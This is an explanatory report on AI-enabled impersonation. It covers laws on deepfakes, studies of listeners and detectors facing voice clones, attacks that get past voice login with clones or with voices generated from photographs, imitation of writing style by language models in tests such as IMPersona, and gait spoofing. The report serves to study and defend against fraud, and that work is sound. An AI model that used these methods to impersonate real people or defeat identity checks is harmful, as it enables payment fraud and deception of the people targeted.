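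A 1991 US law restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, ruled that this includes AI-generated voices, so callers who use them generally need the consent of the person they call. The rule protects people from unwanted calls, so it gives no separate right to the person whose voice was cloned. It is less clear whether the rule covers a fraudster who speaks live through voice-conversion software. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that district courts do not have to follow the commission's reading of the 1991 law, which makes private lawsuits less predictable.

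The NO FAKES bill would go further by giving people a national right over realistic digital copies of both their face and their voice. AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube AI Policy 2026* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026 but that it had not become law by August. Until it does, Americans whose voices have been cloned depend largely on state laws, which differ in scope and usually require a civil claim. YouTube supports the bill, and its representative called for clear legal frameworks alongside the technology to enforce them in Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025).

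Denmark's proposal is the broadest of the four. Its earlier draft protected movements, which could cover a realistic video that imitates the way someone walks. None of these measures protects writing style, which is not a physical characteristic.

| Law or bill | Status | Image | Voice | Writing style | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | In force; removal duty since May 2026 | Intimate images and video | No | No | Only within intimate video |
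| Ruling on AI voices in calls (US) | Issued February 2024 | No | Artificial voices in calls | No | No |
| NO FAKES bill (US) | Approved in committee, June 2026; not law in August | Yes | Yes | No | Not as a separate trait |
| Danish likeness bill | Proposed; government hoped for a start at the turn of the year | Yes | Yes | No | Named in the earlier draft |

All four cover particular acts, such as publishing an imitation or placing a call. Emailing the bookkeeper in the owner's style breaks none of them, although asking for the €38,000 while posing as the owner is still fraud. Other laws require labels on some AI-generated media, but a fraudster is unlikely to comply.

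### Why start with faces?

Intimate-image abuse is the best argument for starting with pictures. A fake nude harms the person it shows because other people can see it, and an email in her writing style or a phone call in her voice would not do the same harm. A law or search tool limited to images therefore leaves a smaller modality gap here than in payment fraud, where an email can lead to the same transfer as a video meeting. Someone who wants to humiliate her could switch to sexual audio or send the pictures privately, where no platform scans them, but removing the pictures from public view would still do some good.

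Some protections also stop at the face for practical reasons. Passports and identity cards carry a photograph but no voice recording, so a bank can compare a new customer's face with a reference that a government has already checked. Face comparison is also the part of a remote identity check that works best. Biometric Update's report on the liveness results describes liveness technology as far behind matching. If a platform had waited until it could search for voices and faces equally well, enrolled people would have had no face protection in the meantime.

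The harm from protecting only the face depends on what the impersonator wants. Customers whose bank checks faces only in its app may reasonably think that it has protected their money. A politician enrolled with YouTube may assume that the software also scans for fake speeches, but it scans only for her face. Payment fraud may not involve a face at all. Of the seven cases compared earlier, only the one at Arup involved a moving synthetic face.

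## Why is a cloned voice hard to catch?

A fraudster on the phone has to convince either the person who answers or a machine that compares voices. People notice a clone only some of the time. Detection software does well on the kinds of clone in its training data but much worse on others. False alarms are also a problem because clones are rare.

### What listeners can hear

Researchers ask listeners two questions: whether two recordings come from the same person, and whether a recording is real or AI-generated. The bookkeeper at the furniture maker normally considers only the first question, probably without noticing.

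Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested whether listeners could tell a clone from the speaker it copied and whether they could tell that a voice was AI-generated. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, and recruited 604 listeners. About half the listeners heard pairs of clips. They judged a clone and a real recording of the same speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, but rarely confused two real speakers who sounded alike. The other half labelled single clips as real or AI-generated. They correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

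In a larger study, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), listeners accepted clones less often, but they also accepted genuine recordings less often. The 1,290 listeners heard recordings of 100 public figures and judged a clone and its source to be the same person in 59% of responses, compared with 69% for two genuine recordings of one person. Those genuine recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, whereas Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips through one web application, which probably made genuine pairs easier to match. In both studies, a clone passed somewhat less often than the real speaker and far more often than a stranger. Tang and Groh's listeners mistook two different people for one in only 26% of responses, even though each pair shared a sex, an age group and a broad accent group.

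Clones are also harder to spot than synthetic voices that imitate nobody. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to tell 40 real voices from 40 clones. The listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. When 50 new listeners repeated the test, the figures were 70% and 72%. Synthetic voices that imitated nobody passed as human only about 40% of the time.

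The same experiments suggest that good clones make people doubt genuine speakers. Listeners called the same 40 real recordings human 81% of the time when the only fakes were invented voices, but only 62% of the time when the fakes were clones. The researchers had cut breaths and hesitations from every clip, which may have removed some useful clues.

There is little evidence on whether colleagues or relatives detect a cloned voice better than strangers do. Tang and Groh's listeners failed to identify the first speaker in 78% of trials, and Lavan and colleagues did not test familiar voices. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 earlier studies. Many found an accuracy of 60% to 80%, but in one, people who heard a clone of a professor they knew recognised it as fake only 37% of the time. They could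 choose among five answers, including "no idea", so the 37% is not directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

Distraction may matter less than one would think. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a simple memory task while they listened to real and cloned newsreaders, and it did not generally make them less accurate at telling them apart. Showing them related news footage improved their accuracy. But a memory task is very different from hearing one's daughter cry for help, so the result may not hold for the fake kidnapping in California.

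*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a small study, used material closer to fraud. Its 22 participants each judged whether 16 clips of phone-scam speech were human or AI-generated, and they were right 37.5% of the time. They showed almost no ability to tell the two apart, so their score seems to have fallen below 50% because they tended to answer "human". Nine of the 22 had taken part in security awareness programmes.

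Evidence on who is easiest to fool is mixed. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an earlier study in which older people did worse, native speakers did better and IT experience made no difference. But Barrington and colleagues found no reliable effect of age. The earlier study also found that people and detectors tend to fail on similar kinds of fakes, so an employee who double-checks a detector by ear may repeat its mistakes.

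Listeners in most of these experiments knew they might hear a fake, which victims usually don't. But unlike the Ferrari executive, they could not question the speaker.

### Why detectors miss new clones

A detector turns a recording into numbers that describe the sound from moment to moment, and a neural network trained on real and fake speech turns those numbers into a score.

Many speech generators finish with a vocoder, which converts a description of the sound into an audible waveform. Vocoders leave small irregularities that people seldom notice. A detection network can score almost perfectly on a benchmark by learning the irregularities of the vocoders used to make its fake clips, but it may then miss a clone made with a different vocoder.

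Detectors can be much less accurate on fakes that circulate online than on benchmarks. AASIST is a widely used detector that relates patterns across time and frequency. According to Beheshti and colleagues, its equal error rate is 0.83% on a standard benchmark from 2019 but 34.8% on In-The-Wild, a collection of fakes that circulated online. When AASIST is set so that its two error rates are equal on In-The-Wild, it misses about a third of the fakes and flags about a third of the genuine recordings.

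Real-world fakes differ from benchmark fakes in several ways at once. *TWINSHIFT* (Hong, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined two of these differences, the speakers and the generator. It trained four detectors on one generator and 50 speakers, then changed the speakers, the generator or both. New speakers raised error rates modestly, but most of the increase came from the new generator. A different team, Hong and colleagues, trained a detector on clones from three programs and tested it on clones from eight newer ones, using 326 clips in all. The table gives the equal error rates, along with the second team's result for background noise.

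| Test | What changed | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, reported by Beheshti and colleagues | Real-world fakes | 0.83% | 34.8% |
| *TWINSHIFT*, average of four detectors | New speakers | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| *TWINSHIFT*, average of four detectors | New generator | 1.0% | 39.6% |
| *TWINSHIFT*, average of four detectors | New speakers and generator | 1.0% | 54.8% |
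| Hong and colleagues, Mandarin speech | Eight newer generators | 0.83% | 24.84% |
| Hong and colleagues, Mandarin speech | Background noise | 0.83% | 16.24% |

An equal error rate above 50% is worse than guessing, because it means that the detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real speech. Norman and Barrington (2026) offer one explanation in *Audio Deepfake Detection Using Temporal Coherence Analysis*. Their detector cuts a recording into two-second segments and calculates 29 statistics on how similar the segments are. For 21 of these statistics, the difference between real and fake speech reversed between the training data and In-The-Wild. By one measure, for example, the training fakes varied less than real speech, while the real-world fakes varied more. A detector that had learned to treat uniform speech as a sign of a fake would then tend to rate the real speech in In-The-Wild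 as more suspicious than the fakes.

Newer detectors start from a general speech model, trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of ordinary recordings before any labelled fakes are used. Beheshti and colleagues left such a model unchanged and trained a small classifier on four of its 24 layers. Its equal error rate on In-The-Wild was 4.94%, about a seventh of AASIST's. That is a real advance, but the figure may overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the layers partly by how well they worked on In-The-Wild. The collection also dates from 2022, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a detector can catch fakes from the generators of 2026. The second Hong team's detector used the same family of speech models and still had an equal error rate of 24.84% on newer systems.

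Equal error rates can also hide a practical problem, because researchers find the threshold that balances the two errors after they know which clips are fake, whereas a bank has to set it beforehand. In *ICLAD*, Chou, Zhu and Koppisetti (2026) therefore fixed the threshold in advance. A leading detector classified 87% of clips correctly on a benchmark, 69% on In-The-Wild and 50% on two other real-world collections. Their own system passes unfamiliar recordings, along with labelled examples, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general AI model. It classified 78% correctly on In-The-Wild and 67% and 55% on the other two, but on the benchmarks it did worse than the ordinary detector. Two of the three researchers work for Reality Defender, which sells detectors, and the third was an intern there.

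Combining detectors may help, since they have different weaknesses. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on 12,000 clips from three recent generators and found that a detector could do well against one generator and fail against another. The paper reports near-perfect results for a commercial detector from UncovAI, but all its authors work for that company.

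### What phone lines and live calls add

Developers can prepare a detector for background noise by adding artificial noise to the training recordings. When Hong and colleagues did this, the equal error rate on noisy speech fell from 16.24% to 2.55%. They had no equivalent remedy for generators missing from the training data.

Ordinary phone lines carry little sound above about 3.4 kilohertz, so they may remove traces that a detector needs. Singh and colleagues note, for example, that one family of generators tends to leave faint periodic patterns at high frequencies. Phone compression also distorts genuine voices, and a detector trained on clean recordings may misclassify them as synthetic.

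Hong and colleagues' results suggest that compression alone need not ruin a detector. They tested their Mandarin-trained system on two English benchmarks, one with speech sent over phone systems and one with speech compressed as it would be online. The equal error rates were 3.48% and 4.59%, despite the change of language. But the fakes in those benchmarks are several years old, so the test does not show how the system would handle a new generator over a poor phone line, as in a fraud in 2026.

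A live call also leaves less time for detection. Most detectors are designed for complete recordings, but a useful warning has to come before the bookkeeper agrees to pay. The software has little speech to analyse in the first few seconds, and if it waits for more, the warning may come too late. Some new generators make detection harder because they are built for conversation. Singh and colleagues describe one that starts speaking after reading only a few words of text and keeps earlier turns in memory, so its voice does not drift between sentences. Older detectors relied partly on such drift and on audible joins.

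Someone also has to run the detector. A bank can install one in its call centre, but the furniture maker's bookkeeper answers an ordinary phone without one. Barrington and colleagues point out that monitoring every phone line and video call would raise privacy concerns.

### A hundred clones in a million calls

Suppose a bank receives a million calls, 100 of them from voice clones, and its detector is wrong about 10% of cloned calls and 10% of genuine ones. The detector catches 90 of the cloned calls, but it also flags 99,990 genuine ones. Only about one flagged call in 1,100 is cloned. If staff spent five minutes checking each flagged call, they would need more than 8,300 hours to find the 90 clones.

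A better detector helps less than one might hope. If it misjudged 1% of clones and 1% of genuine customers, it would catch 99 of 100 clones but also flag 9,999 of 999,900 customers, about a hundred for every clone caught.

The bank can do more by narrowing down the calls first. Suppose 2,000 of the million callers ask to pay a new recipient and call from a number the customer has never used, and 80 of the 100 clones are among them. If the bank runs the original detector on these calls only, it flags 72 clones and 192 genuine customers, so more than one alarm in four is right. The detector flags 90% of clones and 10% of genuine callers in both cases, so an alarm still multiplies the odds that a caller is a clone by nine. The improvement comes from the starting odds, which are one to 9,999 among all calls and one to 24 among the risky ones.

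With the narrower search, the bank misses 28 clones, eight because the detector fails to flag them and 20 because they are in calls it never examines. The bank could instead drop the detector and ring back all 2,000 customers on their known numbers, which should expose all 80 clones in that group. In this example, using the detector saves the bank 1,736 callbacks but lets eight more clones through.

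These numbers are invented, and real signals are less tidy. The multiplication works only if the detector's error rate is the same for risky calls as for others. A customer who calls from abroad on a bad line might look risky and sound synthetic for the same reason. Fraudsters can also avoid triggering some signals, such as by displaying the customer's own number where the phone network doesn't authenticate caller numbers.

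### Voice login

Some banks and public agencies use software to check people's identities by voice. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software turns the phrases a customer speaks at enrolment into a numerical summary and scores later speech against it. Customers like voice login because it works on any phone and gives them nothing to remember.

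Raising the similarity threshold would keep out some clones, but also some genuine customers. Hong and colleagues tested a research system that accepted between 43% and 83% of clones. The clones' average similarity scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, depending on the program that made them. Two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, so no threshold separates the two groups cleanly.

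Tang and Groh propose training voice-verification systems on listeners' judgments, so that a bank could reject a clone that sounds wrong to people even if its measurements match the customer's. This might catch some clones, but when their listeners compared two real recordings of the same person, 31% of responses said the voices belonged to different people, so a system that copied human judgment too closely would turn away many genuine customers.

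Journalists have tested cloned voices against live services, using their own accounts. In February 2023 Joseph Cox, then at Vice, used a clone of his voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. A month later Nick Evershed of Guardian Australia did the same at Centrelink, the Australian welfare service. In 2024 the BBC's Shari Vahl got past voice checks at Santander and Halifax. Cox also had to give his date of birth and Evershed his customer number, details a stranger would have had to find out. Each test shows that a clone could pass, but not how often clones would succeed.

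It is unclear how many institutions still use voice login in 2026. NIST bars it for US federal services, and Microsoft closed its own speaker-recognition service in September 2025. But in July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint, and that this terrified him. In January 2026 Hong and colleagues wrote that millions of people relied on such systems, but they did not name the banks or agencies.

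### A voice guessed from a photograph

A fraudster normally needs a recording to clone a voice. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can I Hear Your Face?*, tested whether a single photograph could be enough to pass a voice login. Their system, FOICE, relies on the link between faces and voices, since sex, age and the shape of the jaw and lips all affect how a person sounds. A photograph reveals little about the throat or the nasal cavity, which also shape the voice, so FOICE fills in those features at random and produces a different guess at the voice on each run.

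The researchers recruited ten people, who enrolled their voices on test accounts with several services, including the Chinese messaging app WeChat. They then played 100 synthetic recordings of each person's voice to a phone. On average, 29.7% of the recordings passed WeChat's voice login, and every participant had at least one that did. The rate varied widely between participants. It was 60% or more for three people, 17% or less for half of the group, and 2% for one person.

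WeChat did not limit failed logins at the time, so an attacker could keep guessing. To see what a limit would do, the researchers tested two academic systems on 1,029 celebrities. One system accepted a FOICE voice on the first attempt for 11% of them and within five attempts for about 29%. The other did so for 29% and about 58%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, five attempts would have worked for 44% and 82%. The shortfall suggests that some people's voices are much harder to guess from their faces than others', and that more attempts on those people add little.

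Commercial systems were harder to fool. At their default settings, Microsoft's service accepted at least one FOICE voice for 0.5% of the speakers tested, and a service from the Chinese company iFlytek did so for 5.7%.

Some of the success on WeChat may have had little to do with faces. For comparison, the researchers cloned the voices of strangers of the same sex and about the same age as each participant, and 9.7% of those recordings passed. A login that accepts about one in ten of these recordings is weak even without FOICE. Using the photograph seems to have tripled the success rate, but part of that gain may come from better sound quality, since the older cloning program used for the comparison often produced noisy speech.

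The researchers also combined a photograph with a short recording and reported much higher success than with the recording alone. But they compared 100 combined voices per person with a single ordinary clone. On the first attempt, the combination did better against one academic system, by 67% to 51%, and slightly worse against the other, by 34% to 40%. The extra attempts therefore account for much of the improvement.

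Detectors at first struggled with FOICE. In *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?*, Nguyen, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) tested four and found equal error rates between 16% and 57%. AASIST caught all 687 fakes but also flagged 965 of the 2,961 genuine clips. At that rate, it would flag about 326,000 genuine customers in the bank's million calls. Another detector flagged no genuine clips but missed 373 of the fakes. A bank might well prefer that detector despite the missed fakes, because clones are rare and AASIST's false alarms would overwhelm its staff.

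Retraining on FOICE voices brought the equal error rate below 0.5% for three of the four detectors and to 15% for the fourth, but it sometimes made them worse at catching other fakes. One detector's accuracy on clips from a different generator fell from 38.7% to 3.9%, although another's improved.

FOICE shows that a photograph of someone's face can weaken a defence that checks only their voice, because face and voice both come from the same body. A company that publishes portraits of its staff may therefore help an attacker even if it keeps recordings of them offline. The attacker would also need the victim's account name and have to get past any password or one-time code.

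The 29.7% result comes from only ten people and one version of WeChat's login, and the company may have changed its settings since. The researchers tested whether the voices fooled machines, not people who knew the speaker. The bookkeeper has heard the owner's voice for years and might immediately reject one generated from his photograph, so on present evidence FOICE is a greater threat to voice logins than to her.

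## Can writing style or gait still show who someone is?

The bookkeeper at the furniture maker knows how the owner writes as well as how he sounds. If he never uses the word "kindly", an email that begins "Kindly arrange the deposit" might make her hesitate. Some software compares writing styles systematically, and other software recognises people by how they walk. Language models still have trouble fooling the software that compares writing, but they can fool readers, and a reader usually decides whether an email is genuine.

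### How software compares two texts

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) describes style as a combination of features such as word choice, sentence structure and punctuation. One use of stylometry is authorship attribution, which is used to identify the most likely author from a small group. In a famous example from 1963, Mosteller and Wallace counted 70 function words, such as "by" and "upon", to work out whether James Madison or Alexander Hamilton had written twelve disputed essays. People use these words whatever the subject, and mostly without thinking.

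*Authorship verification* means checking whether one particular person wrote a text. The bookkeeper needs this because the impostor may be someone she has never heard of.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested six verification programs. One looks for nine-character sequences that two texts share. Another checks whether the doubtful text is closer to the claimed author's writing than to other people's. A third, LambdaG, models how a person uses grammatical words, then calculates how much more probable the text is if that person wrote it. The other three are neural networks that turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same person get similar lists.

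Before running the three simpler programs, Zeng and Nini replaced nouns, verbs and other content words with grammatical labels. Otherwise, two emails might seem to be by the same person just because both mention oak.

Users of a verification program have to choose a threshold, as with a voice login. Gupta and Ishihara used one of the same networks and found an average distance of 0.20 between two product reviews by the same person and 0.37 between reviews by different people. They set the threshold at 0.26, but the two ranges overlapped, so some pairs by the same person looked like the work of different people.

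Those reviews were about 700 words long. Short messages give much weaker evidence, because most of a writer's habits don't appear in them. Suppose the owner uses a semicolon about once in 200 words and the impostor never does. A genuine 40-word email from the owner would lack a semicolon about 82% of the time, so the bookkeeper can infer almost nothing from its absence. The owner would use about ten in 2,000 words, so a text of that length without any would be very suspicious.

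Accuracy also rises with length in tests on real messages. In *AuthBench* (2026), a multilingual test collection, the best equal error rate was 10.4% on short texts and 4.8% on the longest. *GerAV* (2026), which covers German, found a close link between longer messages and better performance, and pooling a person's messages instead of comparing single ones raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. A company could pool years of the owner's emails this way, but the suspicious email would still be only 40 words long.

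### Imitations that software rejects

People imitated each other's writing long before language models existed. Zeng and Nini describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife, Debbie, and emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. The emails deceived some of the people who knew her, but forensic linguists who later analysed them in detail saw that he put semicolons in different grammatical positions than she had.

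Zeng and Nini tested whether a language model would do better. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o samples of real people's emails, text messages or tweets and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in the same style. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them. The six programs mostly rejected the imitations, and the more elaborate instructions did not consistently help.

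Some programs even rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by the wrong person, probably because the model varied its vocabulary too much. People repeat favourite words and phrases, and the software relies partly on these repetitions to recognise a writer.

The programs were least confident about emails, which came from staff at Enron, the American energy company whose correspondence became public after its collapse. *Catch Me If You Can?* also found that models imitated people's styles more closely in emails and news articles than in blogs and forum posts. Business email, which fraudsters often use, may therefore be one of the easier kinds of writing to imitate. Giving the models more samples of a person's writing improved the imitations only a little.

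GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. Gemini 3 Pro did better in Gupta and Ishihara's test, but mostly by copying. With a simple prompt, it reproduced 743 sentences exactly from the samples. With a longer prompt that included an instruction not to copy, it still reproduced 690. When Gupta and Ishihara compared each author's own reviews with one another, they found only 58 exact repeats across all 100 authors.

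Copying sentences is poor evidence that a model has learned someone's style, but it may be enough for fraud. Many short business emails are mostly stock phrases, and an impostor with a few of someone's old emails can reuse that person's greeting and sign-off without AI.

Gupta and Ishihara report that Alperin and colleagues (2025) attacked verification software with openly available language models, using more strategic methods than simple prompting, and that up to 78% of the impersonations succeeded. The failures of simple prompting therefore show that casual imitation is hard, but they don't show that the software can withstand a determined attacker.

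### Imitations that readers accept

Readers are easier to fool. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built AI imitations of 12 people from their private messages. They had 114 people who knew one of the 12 chat by text for three minutes with either the real person or an imitation. The best imitation passed as human in 44% of conversations, compared with 71% for the real people.

That imitation used a small, freely available model, which the researchers retrained on the person's messages and gave a searchable memory of events in their life. Larger models given only a prompt did worse. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 25% of the time and GPT-4o 5%, partly because they sounded too enthusiastic. Retraining the small model on 500 examples was enough to match Claude and cost less than $5 in computing.

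How often two people texted mattered more than how close they were. Some friends and siblings who seldom wrote to the person did badly. A bookkeeper who exchanges emails with the owner every day may therefore be harder to fool than a brother who hears from him twice a year.

Some questions reliably exposed the AI, such as what had happened in a recent football final or what the weather was like where the person was. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work. A model with web access can now answer many questions about the news, but it may still lack the person's location.

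In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) made the impostor's task harder by including the real person in the same chat. A questioner talked to both for up to ten minutes and then had to say which was genuine. When all the players were human and knew one another, the questioners were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from guessing at this sample size.

The researchers then built an AI imitation of their lead author from about 434,000 messages in his archive, a personality test and a short autobiography. Two of his friends took part in each of ten sessions. When the AI competed with a friend who was also imitating him, the questioners chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and the study had only one target, so it can't show whether the AI was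 more convincing than a friend or less convincing than the author.

Several of the friends said that the AI overdid his habits, using too many emojis and repeating the same greeting. One noticed that it did not argue back when he insulted it. Even so, only 6 of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected an AI.

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one volunteer's messages to generate AI replies to questions, then asked five strangers and seven acquaintances to rank these alongside the volunteer's real reply. The strangers preferred one of the AI versions to the real reply, while the acquaintances put the real reply first most often. An impostor may therefore find it easier to fool a new supplier than a longtime colleague.

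None of these studies gave the same imitations to both readers and verification software, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The readers were also more careful than most fraud victims, because they knew they might be talking to an impostor. But the imitators often had years of private messages, which a real fraudster would normally have only after breaking into the target's account. With that access, he can also write from the real address, which gives the bookkeeper even less reason to examine the style.

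### Why spotting AI text does not identify the sender

A detector for AI-written text estimates whether a model wrote an email, but the bookkeeper needs to know whether the email came from the owner. If the owner has a chatbot turn his notes into 200 of the 1,000 emails he sends in a year, a perfect detector would flag all 200 and still miss an impostor who typed his own. A watermark in the text has the same limitation, because it can show that a model produced the words but not who asked for them.

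Many people use AI to edit drafts rather than write them. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found a consistent style in text written by AI but not in text edited by it. A detector may therefore not flag emails that the owner edited with AI, but it may also miss a fraudster's rough draft that AI has improved.

The same problem affects authorship verification. Zeng and Nini suspect that two of their neural networks rejected GPT-4o's imitations partly because the text looked machine-written, whoever it was meant to imitate. If so, the networks might also reject the owner's own emails once a chatbot has rewritten them. A company could add the rewritten emails to his reference samples, but they would resemble everyone else's emails written with the same chatbot.

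### Email filters that learn a sender's style

At least one security firm, Trend Micro, sells verification as a defence against payment fraud. It launched the feature, called Writing Style DNA, in 2018. According to Trend Micro (2018), the software learns an executive's style from past emails and stores measurements of the style, not the text. When an email arrives from outside under the executive's name, the software compares the two styles and warns the recipient if they don't match. SecurityWeek reported at the launch that the software used more than 7,000 characteristics and that the warning also went to the apparent sender and the IT department.

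Trend Micro still lists the feature on a help page for its email product, although the standard licence does not include it. Customers choose which senders to protect, such as the chief executive or finance chief. No published independent test seems to measure how many impostors it catches or how many genuine emails it flags.

The closest independent evidence comes from a different program. Dube (2025), in *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation*, trained separate small neural networks to recognise the emails of two Enron employees. They were right about 97% to 99% of the time. In the two most varied tests, they rejected all 205 emails by other writers and wrongly rejected 3 of 73 genuine emails from one employee and 4 of 73 from the other.

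At the same rates, someone who sends 40 emails a day would have about two of them wrongly flagged, and colleagues might soon ignore the warnings.

The perfect score against other writers is also less impressive than it looks, because none of them was trying to sound like the employee. The fakes were emails by other Enron staff, examples of payment fraud, and genuine emails that GPT-4 had rewritten in the tone of the *New York Times*, which made them less like the employee's own. The network had also been trained on the same kinds of fakes. Dube lists deliberate imitation as a topic for future research.

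Dube designed the system for emails sent from inside a company, since many firms do not scan internal mail. Trend Micro's 2018 description covers emails from outside. An impostor who has taken over someone's real account might therefore get past a filter that checks only outside mail. A style check would be most useful in this case, because the email comes from the genuine address.

### How software recognises a walk

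Software can record gait with a camera or with the sensors in a phone. With video, it usually separates the walker from the background and compares the outlines over several steps. This works at a distance and without the walker's help, but a long coat changes the outline. To train recognition software to handle such changes, *BarbieGait* creates virtual walkers with the skeletons and body shapes of real people and dresses them in different clothes, while keeping each person's movement consistent.

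A phone in a pocket records movement directly, using an accelerometer to measure acceleration and a gyroscope to measure rotation (*iCTGAN*, 2022). *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)* (Kumar, Isik and Phoha, 2020) describes a typical system that cuts the readings into overlapping ten-second segments, each about seven cycles of walking. For each segment, the system calculates features such as the average and the number of peaks, then uses them to decide whether the walker is the phone's owner.

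### Attempts to copy a walk

Most people who tried to imitate someone else's gait failed. The table shows the main experiments with phone or wearable sensors, as Kumar and colleagues summarise them. For the treadmill tests, it gives the share of impostors' segments that the software accepted. For the others, it gives an average error rate.

| Year | Genuine users | How the imitators prepared | Ordinary conditions | With imitation |
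|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 100 | Copied people of similar build | 13% | 13% |
| 2011 | 50 | Trained for five sessions or, in one case, six weeks | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| 2015 | 18 | Trained on a treadmill | 6% | 38% |
| 2017 | 35 | Practised mimics walked beside the target | 13% | 13% |
| 2020 | 18 | Same treadmill recordings, tougher software | 4% | 26% |

The 2011 experiment suggests why imitation is hard. The imitators watched videos of themselves and discussed how to improve, but some got worse with practice and said their walk felt mechanical. A few looked almost identical to the target on video, yet their sensor readings remained far from the target's. An imitation that would convince a human observer may therefore fail a phone's gait check, much as an email that satisfies a reader may fail a stylistic analysis.

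The treadmill helped because it let the imitator control his speed and practise changes in step length, step width and how far he lifted his thighs. He adjusted these until his sensor readings came close to the target's. The tougher software of 2020 accepted 4% of segments from people walking normally, but 26% of the imitator's. The method that made the fewest errors in ordinary tests was the easiest to fool, accepting 2% of other people's segments but 41% of the imitator's. As with voice logins, a good score against strangers is weak evidence of resistance to imitation.

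However, both treadmill studies used the same recordings of a single imitator, so the second does not independently confirm the first. He also needed sensor readings of the target's walk, which people don't post online the way they post photographs and videos of themselves speaking.

The 26% is the chance of passing on a single segment, not of unlocking a door. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a car might open only after five matching segments in a row. If the segments were independent, an imitator with a 26% chance on each would manage this about once in 840 attempts. But the software rejected 11% of genuine segments on average, so the car's owner would fail the first five-segment test about 44% of the time. In practice, neighbouring segments overlap and resemble each other, which would help both the owner and the imitator pass.

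Software can also generate a fake gait without anyone walking, as Duan and colleagues' privacy tool does. Kumar and colleagues mention earlier work that fed synthetic outlines or sensor readings straight into a recognition system. These are injection attacks, so they would not help someone who has to walk past a guarded camera or carry a phone they cannot tamper with.

### Who relies on writing or gait?

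Kumar and colleagues suggest that gait might be used to control access to cars, lockers, cockpits, secure offices and military bases, but they don't present these as existing systems. In November 2018 the Associated Press reported that police in Beijing and Shanghai were already using software to identify people on camera by their gait. A mistake by that software could put the wrong person under suspicion, but it would not open an account or move money. The weaknesses in gait recognition described here were found in laboratory tests, not in confirmed frauds.

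Few organisations have formally adopted writing style as a check on identity, yet people use it as one whenever they think an email "sounds like him". Nobody at the furniture maker has set a threshold for this judgement or tested how often it is wrong, and the bookkeeper may not notice that she is making it. An impostor can imitate the owner's emails from anywhere with a few samples and a chatbot, while someone imitating a gait might need a treadmill, sensor data and a reason to be there in person.

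Gait therefore gives a payment fraudster little to exploit, even if a good imitation can fool software, because a weak modality matters only where someone relies on it. If a car maker began to unlock doors by gait, the treadmill experiments would matter to its customers. Conversely, if the bookkeeper stopped treating a familiar writing style as a reason to pay, even a perfect imitation of the owner's emails would not get the fraudster his €38,000.

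## Which kinds of media can carry proof of where they came from?

If an email came with reliable proof of its sender, the bookkeeper would not need to judge whether it sounds like the owner. Photographs, videos and many other files can carry signed records of their origin, and phone companies in some countries sign the number that a caller displays. Neither system shows who is speaking on a phone call, which fraudsters used in four of the seven cases compared earlier.

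### How a Content Credential works

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The group calls each record a Content Credential, or a *manifest* in its technical documents. C2PA (2026) uses a photograph as its example in version 2.3 of the specification.

When someone takes a picture, the camera first collects statements about it, such as the camera's details and the location, for a record called a *manifest*. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, every standard manifest must state whether the file is new or an existing one opened for editing. The camera also calculates a *hash* of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The hash ties the manifest to that picture, so nobody can move the manifest to a different picture unnoticed.

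The camera then lists the statements in a *claim* and signs it with a private key, which is a secret number. Only someone with the private key can make the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. An outside authority issues a certificate identifying the key's holder, and C2PA publishes a list of the authorities it trusts.

If the photographer later crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a second manifest with a new hash and signature and keeps the first. A careful editor can build up a full history this way, but C2PA (2025) acknowledges that it may have gaps, because someone can edit the file in a program that records nothing.

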